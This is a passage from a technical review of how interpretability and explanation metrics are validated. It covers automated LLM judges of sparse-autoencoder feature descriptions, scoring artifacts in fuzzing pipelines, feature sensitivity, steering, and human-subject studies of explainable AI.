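This comparison favors the intruder test because people and Claude did the same task. Fuzzing and detection also depend on a written description, so they could correlate less with the human scores even if they measured the quality of descriptions perfectly. To find out how well they measure it, a study would have to test how well people can use the descriptions to predict where the features fire.

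The last row is a text version of the Machine Interpretability Score used for vision units. It replaces the participant with a small model that turns each snippet into a list of numbers, and then compares the lists. This works much worse than comparing images with DreamSim. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the numbers reflect the snippet as a whole and depend very little on which token the feature fires on.

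Agreement with human scores also depends on which model is the judge. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores correlated at 0.64 with the human ones. The larger models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human scores (0.77 to 0.84).

### Human checks of judges in 2026

Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as their judge and tested it against three people recruited at a university. Each person wrote descriptions of 30 features and then predicted whether each feature would fire in 15 new snippets, for a total of 450 predictions per person. On average, 97.3% of these predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. But the accuracy scores calculated for each feature from the human predictions had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74 with those calculated from the model's. For individual annotators, the correlation ranged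 from 0.63 to 0.86.

Both figures can be right because nearly all the features scored well. A mismatch rate of 2.7% is about 12 of the 450 predictions. In each mismatch, one side is right and the other wrong, which moves the feature's two scores apart by one snippet in 15. If the human and model scores have the same average and the same variance *V*, their correlation is

*r* = 1 − *D* / (2*V*)

where *D* is the average squared difference between a feature's two scores. Suppose the 12 mismatches fall on 12 different features, half in each direction. Measured in snippets, *D* is 12/30 = 0.4. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.88 snippets, or about 6 percentage points, *V* is 0.77 and *r* is 0.74. If the features varied three times as much in quality, the same 12 mismatches would give a correlation of 0.97.

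Easy snippets alone still can't explain the 97.3% agreement. If the person and the model were each right on 92% of the snippets, about the average score in the paper, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only 85%. GPT-5-mini can therefore replace these annotators for single predictions, but it is less reliable for choosing the best of 30 good features. The annotators also wrote their own descriptions, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the descriptions rather than in judgement.

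The paper also uses the judge to compare five ways of training an autoencoder. Four of them have average scores between 0.912 and 0.924. The user study included features from only two of the five, so it cannot show whether people would rank the methods in the same order. GPT-5 gave very similar averages, but it comes from the same company as GPT-5-mini and may share its biases.

Two other teams tested a different kind of judge. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a judge rates from 1 to 5 how well an explanation connects the text that activates a feature with the feature's effect on what the model writes. Two researchers rated explanations of 40 features without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. The judge's scores had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the researchers' ratings, and each researcher made the same pass-or-fail decision as the judge on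 more than 90% of the features. Both researchers were specialists, though, and neither had to predict what a feature does.

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation to images. They divided each image into 16 squares, had one model write a caption for each square, and gave the captions to a second model, which described the feature and predicted its activation in every square. They compared this second model's scores on individual images with those of people who did the same task by eye. The correlation was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but it came from 14 images and two features, one for branches and one for water. Two features are too few to test whether the score ranks features as people would. The model also scored higher on average than the participants on both features, so a high score does not guarantee that people would do equally well.

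| Study | Features | People | What they did | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 | The authors | Found intruders | Spearman 0.85 |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 | 3 annotators | Wrote descriptions, predicted firing | 97.3% of predictions, *r* = 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 | 2 researchers | Rated explanations | Spearman 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 2 | 16 survey participants | Wrote descriptions, predicted activation | *r* = 0.62 across 14 images |

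### Answering correctly without the explanation

A judge's score is supposed to measure how much the description helps. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested whether someone could do well on the same items without any description. This is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and Chen plans to release the code on publication, so the results still need independent confirmation.

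Chen took fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, their descriptions and the judges' answers. The main sample has 1,001 stored runs on 500 random features of the language model GPT-2 small. The judges, nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. Chen compared them with a rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the snippet's centre token is marked, and this rule reached 0.979.

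The cause is the way the pipeline builds its items. It cuts each snippet in which the feature fires to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of these snippets. The pipeline marks the tokens with strong activations, which nearly always include the ninth. In snippets where the feature doesn't fire, it marks randomly chosen positions, but it resets the random number generator to the same starting value every time. The marks therefore land in the same places in every such snippet of a run, and almost never on the ninth token.

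The number of marks also reveals the answer. In a firing snippet, the pipeline marks only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. In each of the other snippets, it marks as many tokens as the average number that fire at all in a firing snippet. As a result, firing snippets have 1.9 marks on average and the others 3.6. A rule based only on the number of marks reached 0.969.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code but was not certain which version had produced the runs. The marks in firing snippets follow from the stored activations, but their positions in the other snippets depend on the code. If those positions were completely random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would leave the centre unmarked only about 79% of the time, and the centre rule's balanced accuracy would fall from 0.979 to 0.880. That is still above the judges' 0.838, but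 the rule would beat the judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant majority. The 0.969 is more secure because it depends on the number of marks, not their positions.

Newer pipelines have other versions of the problem. Neuronpedia's later runs on a Gemma model use 127-token snippets in which the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule does little better than guessing. But counting marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the judges. In the current version of delphi, open-source code from the research group EleutherAI, every non-firing snippet has a mark on the 25th of its 32 tokens, while only 4% of firing snippets do. Answering yes when that token has no mark scores 0.978. These rules don't work on SAEBench because it shows its snippets without marks.

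OpenAI's data from 2023 contain a similar cue for simulation. The files list the five snippets with the strongest activations first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity in the first five snippets and none in the rest had an average correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not see the order of the snippets, so it could not have used this cue. Still, the comparison shows that a judge needs to know little about individual words to score higher than GPT-4 did. Someone who knew only each snippet's average activation would score 0.288, even though differences between snippets account for only about 8% of the variation (0.288²).

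### Whether the judges use the cue

Judges may not use the shortcuts available to them. The best evidence comes from items where the centre mark suggests the wrong answer, but in a sample of 50 features each of three judges had only 16 of these. The judges accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 firing snippets without a centre mark and rejected all five non-firing snippets with one, so they do not seem to have followed the centre rule. They may have made some use of the number of marks, since their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where counting marks works well (Spearman correlations of about 0.3). Another possibility is that the judges and the counting rule both do well on features that fire on a single, obvious word.

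A more direct check is to give the judge a different feature's description. If the score hardly changes, the original description contributed little to it. Chen used this control for simulation, on new 64-token snippets of ordinary web text. Some snippets contained the peak at a random position, and others did not contain it.

| Predictions for 49 features | Average correlation with true activations |
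|---|---|
| Jev, right description | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled descriptions | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right description | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled descriptions | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |

Jev is a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. Its maker has not disclosed how it works. Both models clearly used the descriptions. On Neuronpedia's cropped snippets, by contrast, both scored lower than a rule that always predicts activity at the centre of the snippet.

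Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if the judge beats every explanation-free rule on the same items and loses its advantage when the descriptions are shuffled. The first condition is stricter than necessary. A judge that ignores the marks' positions and carefully reads an imperfect description might reach 0.838 where a nearly perfect cue gives 0.979, and its scores could still separate good descriptions from bad ones. But the 0.838 alone doesn't show that the judge worked this way, so a shuffled control should accompany it.

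Researchers mostly use these scores to rank features, descriptions or autoencoders, so the cue would do less harm if it raised all scores equally. Chen tested this with Jev on the 49 features, using a decision rule fixed in advance. Simulation scores on the cropped snippets had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with scores on the new snippets and 0.51 with the success of the centre rule. The cue was therefore related to the scores, but the test did not show that it changed the ranking. Scores averaged 0.478 on the cropped snippets and 0.331 on the new ones, but the new snippets were also longer and contained more random text.

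The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Chen ran it on artificial rankings that mixed the true order with the effect of cropping, it detected harm every time only when cropping had a weight of at least 0.7. Jev also could not reliably identify the best of several descriptions of the same feature, since two halves of the same data often gave different results. Chen concludes only that the published rankings have not been shown to be wrong.

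These problems are fairly simple to fix. For simulation, developers can cut snippets at random positions, as Chen did. For fuzzing, they can copy the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen firing snippet onto each non-firing one. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, any rule based on the marks alone has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. Chen proves this but has not yet built such items. The intruder test should be checked for a similar problem, because its highlights fall on random tokens in the intruder, and a participant might find the intruder by looking for a highlighted "of" or "the".

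### Random networks and pipeline settings

Even a judge that reads the description and agrees with people can give a high score to a feature that reveals little about the model. Chen cites a 2026 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which reports that autoencoders get good scores even when they are trained on a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that has random parameters and has learned nothing.

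The judges may still be right. Even a random network receives different numbers for different words, so an autoencoder could find a feature that fires only on "round". A description saying so would be correct, and people would agree with it, but the feature would reflect the input text rather than anything the network had learned to do with it. Researchers who claim that a network learned a feature should therefore also report the score for a random network of the same design, and interpret only the difference between the two scores.

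Scores also depend on factors that have nothing to do with the feature. Chen, van der Ben and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) that the choice of text collection and the random draw of examples changed scores more than the design of the autoencoder did, and also changed which features scored highest. A difference between two papers' scores may therefore reflect their pipelines more than their autoencoders.

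Chen found that a delphi setting named for centring the snippets does the opposite, and that delphi took 10 of the 50 test snippets for each feature from examples the explainer had already seen. Chen also recalculated activations on Neuronpedia's snippets. The recalculated activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with the stored values when the usual start-of-text marker was included, but only 0.08 when it was left out.

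### Features that miss what they seem to detect

Suppose a feature fires on many harmful requests and on nothing else. A judge given the description "harmful requests" will do well at detection, because all the snippets that make the feature fire are harmful requests and the random snippets rarely are. The score would be the same if the feature missed half of all harmful requests, since the missed requests would rarely appear in the test. The intruder test doesn't detect these misses either, so anyone who used the feature as an alarm would discover them only after harmful requests had gone unflagged.

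Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such misses. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets on which a feature fires and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They used no written description of the feature, so a vague description could not have caused a low score.

The study sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 2B. It dropped features that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets or that often stopped firing when the snippets were shortened, leaving 2,061. Among them, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these high scorers, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Sensitivity and interpretability correlated at 0.24.

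Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts, so the team had people check them. Annotators compared each text with several snippets that activate the feature, without knowing where the text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the snippets, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related. This is good evidence that features do fail to activate on suitable texts, at least among the high-scoring features in the check.

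The problem affects about 6% of the high-scoring features in this sample, but the true share could be higher, since the filter may have favoured simple features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders. One known cause is that a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Jin and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that begin with S, which may not activate on "short" because another feature already represents that word. Their training method reduced this effect without noticeably changing the judge's scores, so the team needed a separate measure to detect the improvement.

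### Causal role and steering

All the scores so far except Liu and colleagues' concern the text that makes a feature fire, not what the feature does to the model's output. According to Chen, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a description can have a high simulation score and still miss a neuron's causal role. To test that role, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect.

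Liu and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten", but amplifying it makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". The explanation "fires on words for cats" would score very well in detection, but it would not lead a reader to expect this effect. Among features for which the team had reliable descriptions of both the input and the output, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. The team therefore describes and scores the input, the output and the connection between them separately.

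Many researchers want to use features to steer a model, amplifying a feature while the model writes to push the text towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared each autoencoder's interpretability score with how well its features steered. A language model graded each steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three grades.

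Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was strongest among the autoencoders that use the fewest features at a time (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among those that use the most.

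Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, which roughly doubled the steering scores. They report that the link with interpretability vanished for these features (τ = −0.07), but this figure compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after it. For example, selection could raise a more interpretable autoencoder's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.25. The second would gain more (150% against 100%), but the first would still be better for steering. The result does not show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering features. Testing that would require correlating interpretability with the steering scores after selection, and having people check a sample of the steered texts, since a language model assigned both scores.

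## Whether simplified human tests predict usefulness in real tasks

Researchers have mostly validated proxies with simplified tests. Participants found intruder words, chose between two photographs or predicted a classifier's answer, but they rarely had to make the kind of decision that explanations should support. Because these tests are themselves proxies for real use, an automatic measure that agrees closely with one also shares its faults.

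### Two links instead of one

The path from a proxy to real use has two links:

computed score → simplified test with people → real task

A validation study usually measures only the first. Suppose that both links are strong, with a correlation of 0.7 each. It is tempting to assume that the computed score must then go with success in the real task, but the lowest possible correlation between the two ends is

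0.7 × 0.7 − √[(1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)] = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

A proxy can therefore correlate well with a simplified human test, and that test with the real task, even when the proxy and the real task are unrelated. For example, people's success at predicting a model might depend equally on two unrelated qualities of an explanation, clear wording and completeness. A proxy that measures only clear wording will correlate with success at prediction at 0.71. If success in the real task depends only on completeness, it will also correlate with success at prediction at 0.71, but its correlation with the proxy will be zero.

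If an automatic score correlates positively with a simplified human test, and the test correlates positively with a real task, the score is certain to correlate positively with the real task only if the squares of those two correlations add up to more than 1. The Machine Interpretability Score for vision units had a correlation of 0.80 with people's success at the two-image task. That success would need a correlation above 0.6 with a real task to guarantee a positive correlation between the score and the real task, and the study did not include a real task.

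### Predicting an AI's decision and making one's own

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues ran a simplified task and a more realistic one with nearly the same materials. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. For half of the plates, the explanation showed four similar plates with known fat content, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

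In the first experiment, participants saw the plate's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, participants made the decision themselves. After exclusions, the first experiment had 183 participants and the second had 102. Of those 102, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, and the rest saw recommendations alone or had no AI.

| | Example plates | Ingredient lists |
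|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
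| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's trust and preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the decision task, people preferred ingredient lists but were significantly worse at overruling the AI's mistakes when they had the lists. The team repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and reports the same main results.

People predicted the AI equally well with both types of explanation, so the prediction test missed this difference in catching mistakes but did not favour the wrong type. Overall accuracy in the decision task was also about the same, at roughly 74% and 73% if one combines the figures for right and wrong recommendations. Trust ratings in the prediction test were higher for the type that later helped people catch mistakes. But with only two types to compare, a measure unrelated to usefulness would still rate the better one higher half the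 time.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention. Predicting the AI's decision requires studying the explanation, but people who only have to judge a plate can accept the AI's recommendation without doing so. Participants in the prediction task found ingredient lists more mentally demanding, and the team suspects that people in the decision task avoided this effort by relying on the AI.

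A third study, with 11 people who thought aloud during the decision task, gives this idea some support. Eight of them preferred the example plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them examine the explanations more closely. But most were graduate students in their twenties, which could also explain the difference.

This finding agrees with a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Participants who could see a small model's weights were better at simulating the model but worse at correcting its mistakes.

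### When two simplified tests disagree

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared two prediction tests, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's prediction and an explanation, and then predicts the model's output for an altered version of the input. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 answers about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for personal income.

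In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. As in the study by Colin and colleagues, the new inputs came without explanations, which might have revealed the model's output. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not succeed by working out the correct answer.

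The team tested five methods. LIME approximates the model near one input with a linear formula, and Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction. The prototype method shows a similar typical case, and the decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. The composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and marks statistically significant changes with an asterisk. The first two columns group the answers one way, and the last two group the same answers another way.

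| Method | Income data | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3* | 1.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 1.7 | 3.7 | −2.6 | 9.5* |
| Decision boundary | 5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 0.3 | 3.8 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The methods rank in nearly opposite orders on the two tests, with a rank correlation of −0.7, so no proxy could have matched both. But these orders could easily change with new participants, because the margins of error are 8 to 13 points. Even the two significant results could be false positives, since the table contains 20 comparisons.

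A real difference is also plausible, because participants in the forward test had to remember what they had learned, and some reported finding this hard. In the counterfactual test, the explanation was next to the input. A doctor who reads each explanation along with the patient's record is in a situation more like the counterfactual test.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers in the counterfactual test. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. Ratings could still be useful, since a gain of five percentage points per rating step would be a useful signal. But they can also mislead, because people rated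 the composite explanations among the best although these had no clear effect on accuracy.

### Algorithms in place of participants

To choose which explanation methods deserve a human study, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed SimEvals. The procedure is:

1. Choose a question that participants would have to answer, such as what the model will predict.
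2. Collect many cases with the information that a participant would see, including the explanation, and the correct answer.
3. Train a machine-learning algorithm to answer the question from that information.
4. Test the algorithm on new cases, and repeat the procedure for each explanation method.

If the algorithm answers more accurately with one method's explanations than with another's, the first method's explanations contain more usable information about the question. The team compared SimEvals with people on three questions. It took the human results for the first question from Hase and Bansal, and recruited 20 people per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the other two. A GAM is a model that predicts by adding the values of separate curves, one for each variable.

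| Question | Information | Algorithm correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Will raising one variable raise the output? | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Did the training data contain a certain error? | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
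| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Model's prediction only | 67% | 41% |

Large gaps in the algorithm's accuracy matched gaps in people's accuracy. On the second question, only LIME helped either the algorithm or people much. Small gaps in the algorithm's accuracy did not reliably predict people's results. SHAP came second for the algorithm but last for people, who did no better than guessing with any method except LIME. The team advises researchers to interpret only clear differences.

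The comparison for the first question is less direct than it appears in the table. The algorithm had to give the prediction for an input after receiving an explanation of that same input, which Hase and Bansal avoided in their forward test. The human percentages also match Hase and Bansal's averages across forward and counterfactual tests on the income data. The other two comparisons are better evidence because people and the algorithm worked on the same cases.

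SimEvals leave out how researchers present an explanation, how much effort it takes to read and which biases people bring to it. An algorithm never skips the explanation, so it cannot reproduce the shift in attention that Buçinca and colleagues suspect. It can also use information that no reader would notice. If the last decimal place of every attribution encoded the model's output, the algorithm could learn to answer perfectly from digits that would not help people.

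A poor result is more informative than a good one. If a suitable algorithm cannot answer the question after seeing many examples, the explanations probably contain little that would help people either, unless people have background knowledge that the algorithm lacks. Chen and colleagues present SimEvals as a way to inform human studies, not to replace them. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) also trains algorithms to stand in for people, using the correct answers. Algorithms trained this way represent an ideal reader and do not learn to make people's mistakes.

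### Language models as participants

Researchers can give a language model much the same instructions as a human participant, without training it for the study. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of causal and counterfactual explanations with seven language models. The models rated explanations and predicted an AI's decisions about drivers' alcohol limits and the safety of unfamiliar chemicals. Their responses reproduced most of the original study's conclusions, but the results depended on the model and on whether it could see its earlier answers.

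Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, compared the predictions of language models and people case by case. They asked 32 computer-science students to predict how four systems would answer true-or-false questions about tables, given each system's explanation. Language models made the same prediction as the students in 71% to 91% of cases. As with Jin and colleagues' judge, they agreed partly because both were usually right. With the best system's explanations, students predicted correctly 93% of the time and the model Qwen2.5 did so 91% of the time. They agreed on 91% of cases, compared with about 85% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

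The explanations that worked best for the students and for four of the five language models came from the same system, which is useful for choosing a system. But the language models' preferences correlated strongly (0.79) with their own success at prediction, and Hase and Bansal did not find this correlation in people. The students did not rank the explanations, so it is unclear whether the task or the kind of participant explains the difference.

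*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), the broadest test so far, adapted five earlier human studies for 14 language models. For all but the loan study, it measured whether a language model ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had.

| Original study | Conditions compared | Average rank correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
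| Learning a rule from explained examples | 3 | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| Judging incomes with an AI's advice | 3 | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
| Improving a medical model | 3 | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
| Willingness to follow loan advice | – | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

The overall average correlation is 0.65. But three conditions can be ordered in only six ways, and three of those give a correlation of at least 0.5, so a language model that ordered the conditions at random would have a positive correlation half the time. The better evidence from the rule-learning study is that eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, whereas random ordering would produce about two exact matches. However, the human averages were close (63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%), and the reported confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty in their order.

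The loan study instead correlates how small the changes in a counterfactual are with the language model's stated willingness to make them. People showed a moderate relation of this kind in the original study, so a higher correlation is not necessarily closer to human behaviour. A model with a correlation of 0.76 may tie willingness to the size of the changes more closely than people do.

The clearest failures came from two of the more realistic tasks. In the original study on improving a medical model, 70 healthcare professionals edited training data using different dashboards. Two recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, both had correlations of −0.5 with the human order in this task, although they matched it exactly in the rule-learning and income studies. Kenny and colleagues found that models had trouble interpreting the information and using feedback from earlier attempts.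 In a second task with AI advice, on guessing professions from short biographies, the models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference. The average of 0.65 excludes that task.

The paper also derives a condition under which a language model will rank two explanations correctly. Its errors can be large, but they must differ by less than the gap between the human averages. Suppose people are right 64% of the time with one explanation and 59% with another, while a language model is right 90% and 87% of the time. The model's scores are 26 and 28 points too high. These errors differ by two points, less than the human gap of five, so the model ranks the explanations correctly. If the second error were 33 points, the model would score 92% with the worse explanation and reverse the order.

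Language models are therefore least reliable for comparing explanations of similar quality. Without human data, researchers cannot know how much the errors differ. They also cannot assume that the average over these five studies applies to a new study, because much of the original material was unavailable and the team had to rebuild or replace it.

Evidence from outside explanation research is also mixed. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared 30 people with GPT-4o, which was an old model by then. They found that GPT-4o showed signs of bias and a lack of depth, which kept it from simulating people accurately. *ConSim* (2025) tests explanations on language models at a scale that would be impractical with people. It treats the results as an approximation and a reason to invest in human studies.

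### When a simplified test is enough

Simplified tests can separate causes that occur together in real use. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. A heat map marked the part of each line that supposedly determined the answer. The marked part overlapped with the part that actually did by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Researchers could not run this experiment in a working hospital, because the true overlap is usually unknown there and it would be wrong to mislead doctors on purpose.

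People predicted the AI less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. These results help interpret Colin and colleagues' earlier finding that attributions with better deletion scores were no more useful to people. Large differences in faithfulness can matter even if small ones do not, and the attribution methods in that study also differed in appearance and complexity. But accurate prediction did not guarantee complete understanding, since some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI accurately and then described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used.

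Another argument for simplified tests is that they can rule out useless explanations with little effort. This works if the real task requires the ability that the test measures. A bed manager who plans around a model's future outputs needs to predict them, so an explanation that does not help with prediction is of little use for planning. But someone checking a single recommendation may not need to predict anything. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' examples, the ingredient list includes "bacon" for a plate with beets, and a reader can spot the mistake without knowing what the AI will conclude from it.

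The participants also need to be at least as able to use the explanation as its real users. If attentive people with enough background knowledge cannot use it, busy people with the same knowledge probably cannot either. But a layperson's failure to use a medical explanation is weak evidence that doctors would fail too. The test must also be precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Anchor's five-point improvement on the income data had a margin of error of almost nine points, so that result is no reason to discard Anchor.

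Passing a simplified test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the test makes people pay attention to the explanation, which they may not do in a real task. To claim that an explanation improves decisions, a researcher needs to have people make decisions, including some where the model is wrong.

Asking people for a decision instead of a prediction need not cost much more. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2 per person for the prediction task and $5 for the decision task, or $400 and $565 in total. Most of the expense of realistic studies comes from recruiting specialists and working in real institutions. The Medellín team could give hospital staff the records of past patients, show them the model's output with and without an explanation, and ask how long to reserve each bed. Such a study would lack the pressure of a busy ward, but it would show whether the staff notice when the model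 is wrong.

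## Attempts to say in general which proxies are reasonable

A validation covers one proxy, one kind of explanation and one task, and a researcher with a different task has to guess whether the result still applies. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to replace the guess with a general account. They listed three open questions, each linking two of their levels of evaluation:

- Which proxies are best for which real applications?
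- What must a simplified task keep from the real one?
- Which factors characterise a good proxy for explanation quality?

For the hospital in Medellín, the questions would be whether the number of variables predicts how well staff plan beds, whether a laboratory version of bed planning needs time pressure, and whether a proxy should also count the diagnosis groups contained in one variable.

### A table of tasks and methods

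Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed to answer such questions with a table of data. It would have a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and people's measured performance in each cell. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helps American doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. An algorithm would then factorise the table, finding a few numbers for each task and each method that together reproduce the cells. Recommender systems use the same technique to predict how someone will rate a film.

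In the invented example below, each cell is the gain in accuracy over having no explanation, in percentage points. Two hidden factors produce it:

gain = need for speed × quickness to read + need for completeness × completeness

The brackets show each task's two needs and each method's two strengths.

| Task | Short rule list (4, 1) | All the model's weights (1, 4) | Similar past cases (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
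| Bedside diagnosis (3, 1) | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Bias audit (1, 3) | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Loan review (2, 2) | 10 | 10 | not tested |

Researchers would see only the gains. In both tested columns, the gain for loan review is the average of the two gains above it. If two factors explain the whole table, the missing gain must also be the average of the two above it, which is 12. Past cases would then be the best choice for loan review, even though they came second on both of the other tasks.

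A table that needs two factors has rank 2. A table of *m* tasks and *n* methods with rank *r* has *r*(*m* + *n* − *r*) free parameters. A 20 × 20 table therefore has 400 cells but, at rank 2, only 2 × (20 + 20 − 2) = 76 free parameters. In principle, researchers could run 76 well-chosen experiments and calculate the other 324 results.

### What has to hold for the table to work

In practice, 76 experiments would not be enough. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests a network that fills in incomplete tables. When 40% of the cells were visible and the rank was 1/64 of the table's size, a linear formula could recover the hidden factors from the network's internal representations almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.99). Those tables had no measurement error and about 13 visible cells per free parameter, compared with about two if 40%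 of the 20 × 20 table were visible.

Measurement error would be considerable. If people are right about 70% of the time, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two methods needs about 8,000 independent decisions with each method. At that precision, even 76 cells would take about 600,000 decisions, many of them by specialists.

The factors also have to combine roughly as in the formula. If an explanation helped only when it was both quick enough and complete enough, the gains would not add up, and the table would need more factors. Each task can be measured in its own unit, since multiplying a row by a constant leaves the rank unchanged. The missing cells must also resemble the tested ones, which is unlikely if researchers try methods only where they expect them to succeed. Factorisation alone cannot predict anything for a task with no results.

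Even when a factorisation succeeds, other sets of factors can fit the same table. "Overall quality" and "speed rather than completeness" give the same table here, with needs of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0) and strengths of (5, 3), (5, −3) and (6, 0). *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026), which factorises tables of similarities, addresses a related problem by allowing only non-negative dimensions. Here, that rule would exclude the version with negative numbers, but not every other mixture of speed and completeness. It also couldn't represent an explanation that makes people worse at a task, as visible weights sometimes did in the apartment-price experiments.

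Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that the table would be expensive and that naming its dimensions would take repeated guessing and checking. They call for shared collections of real problems with experts available to work through them, such as clinical cases in which the doctor knows something that the model does not. No completed table of this kind has become a standard resource. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Doshi-Velez, still describe it as an open question how to design simplified tasks that keep an application's essentials.

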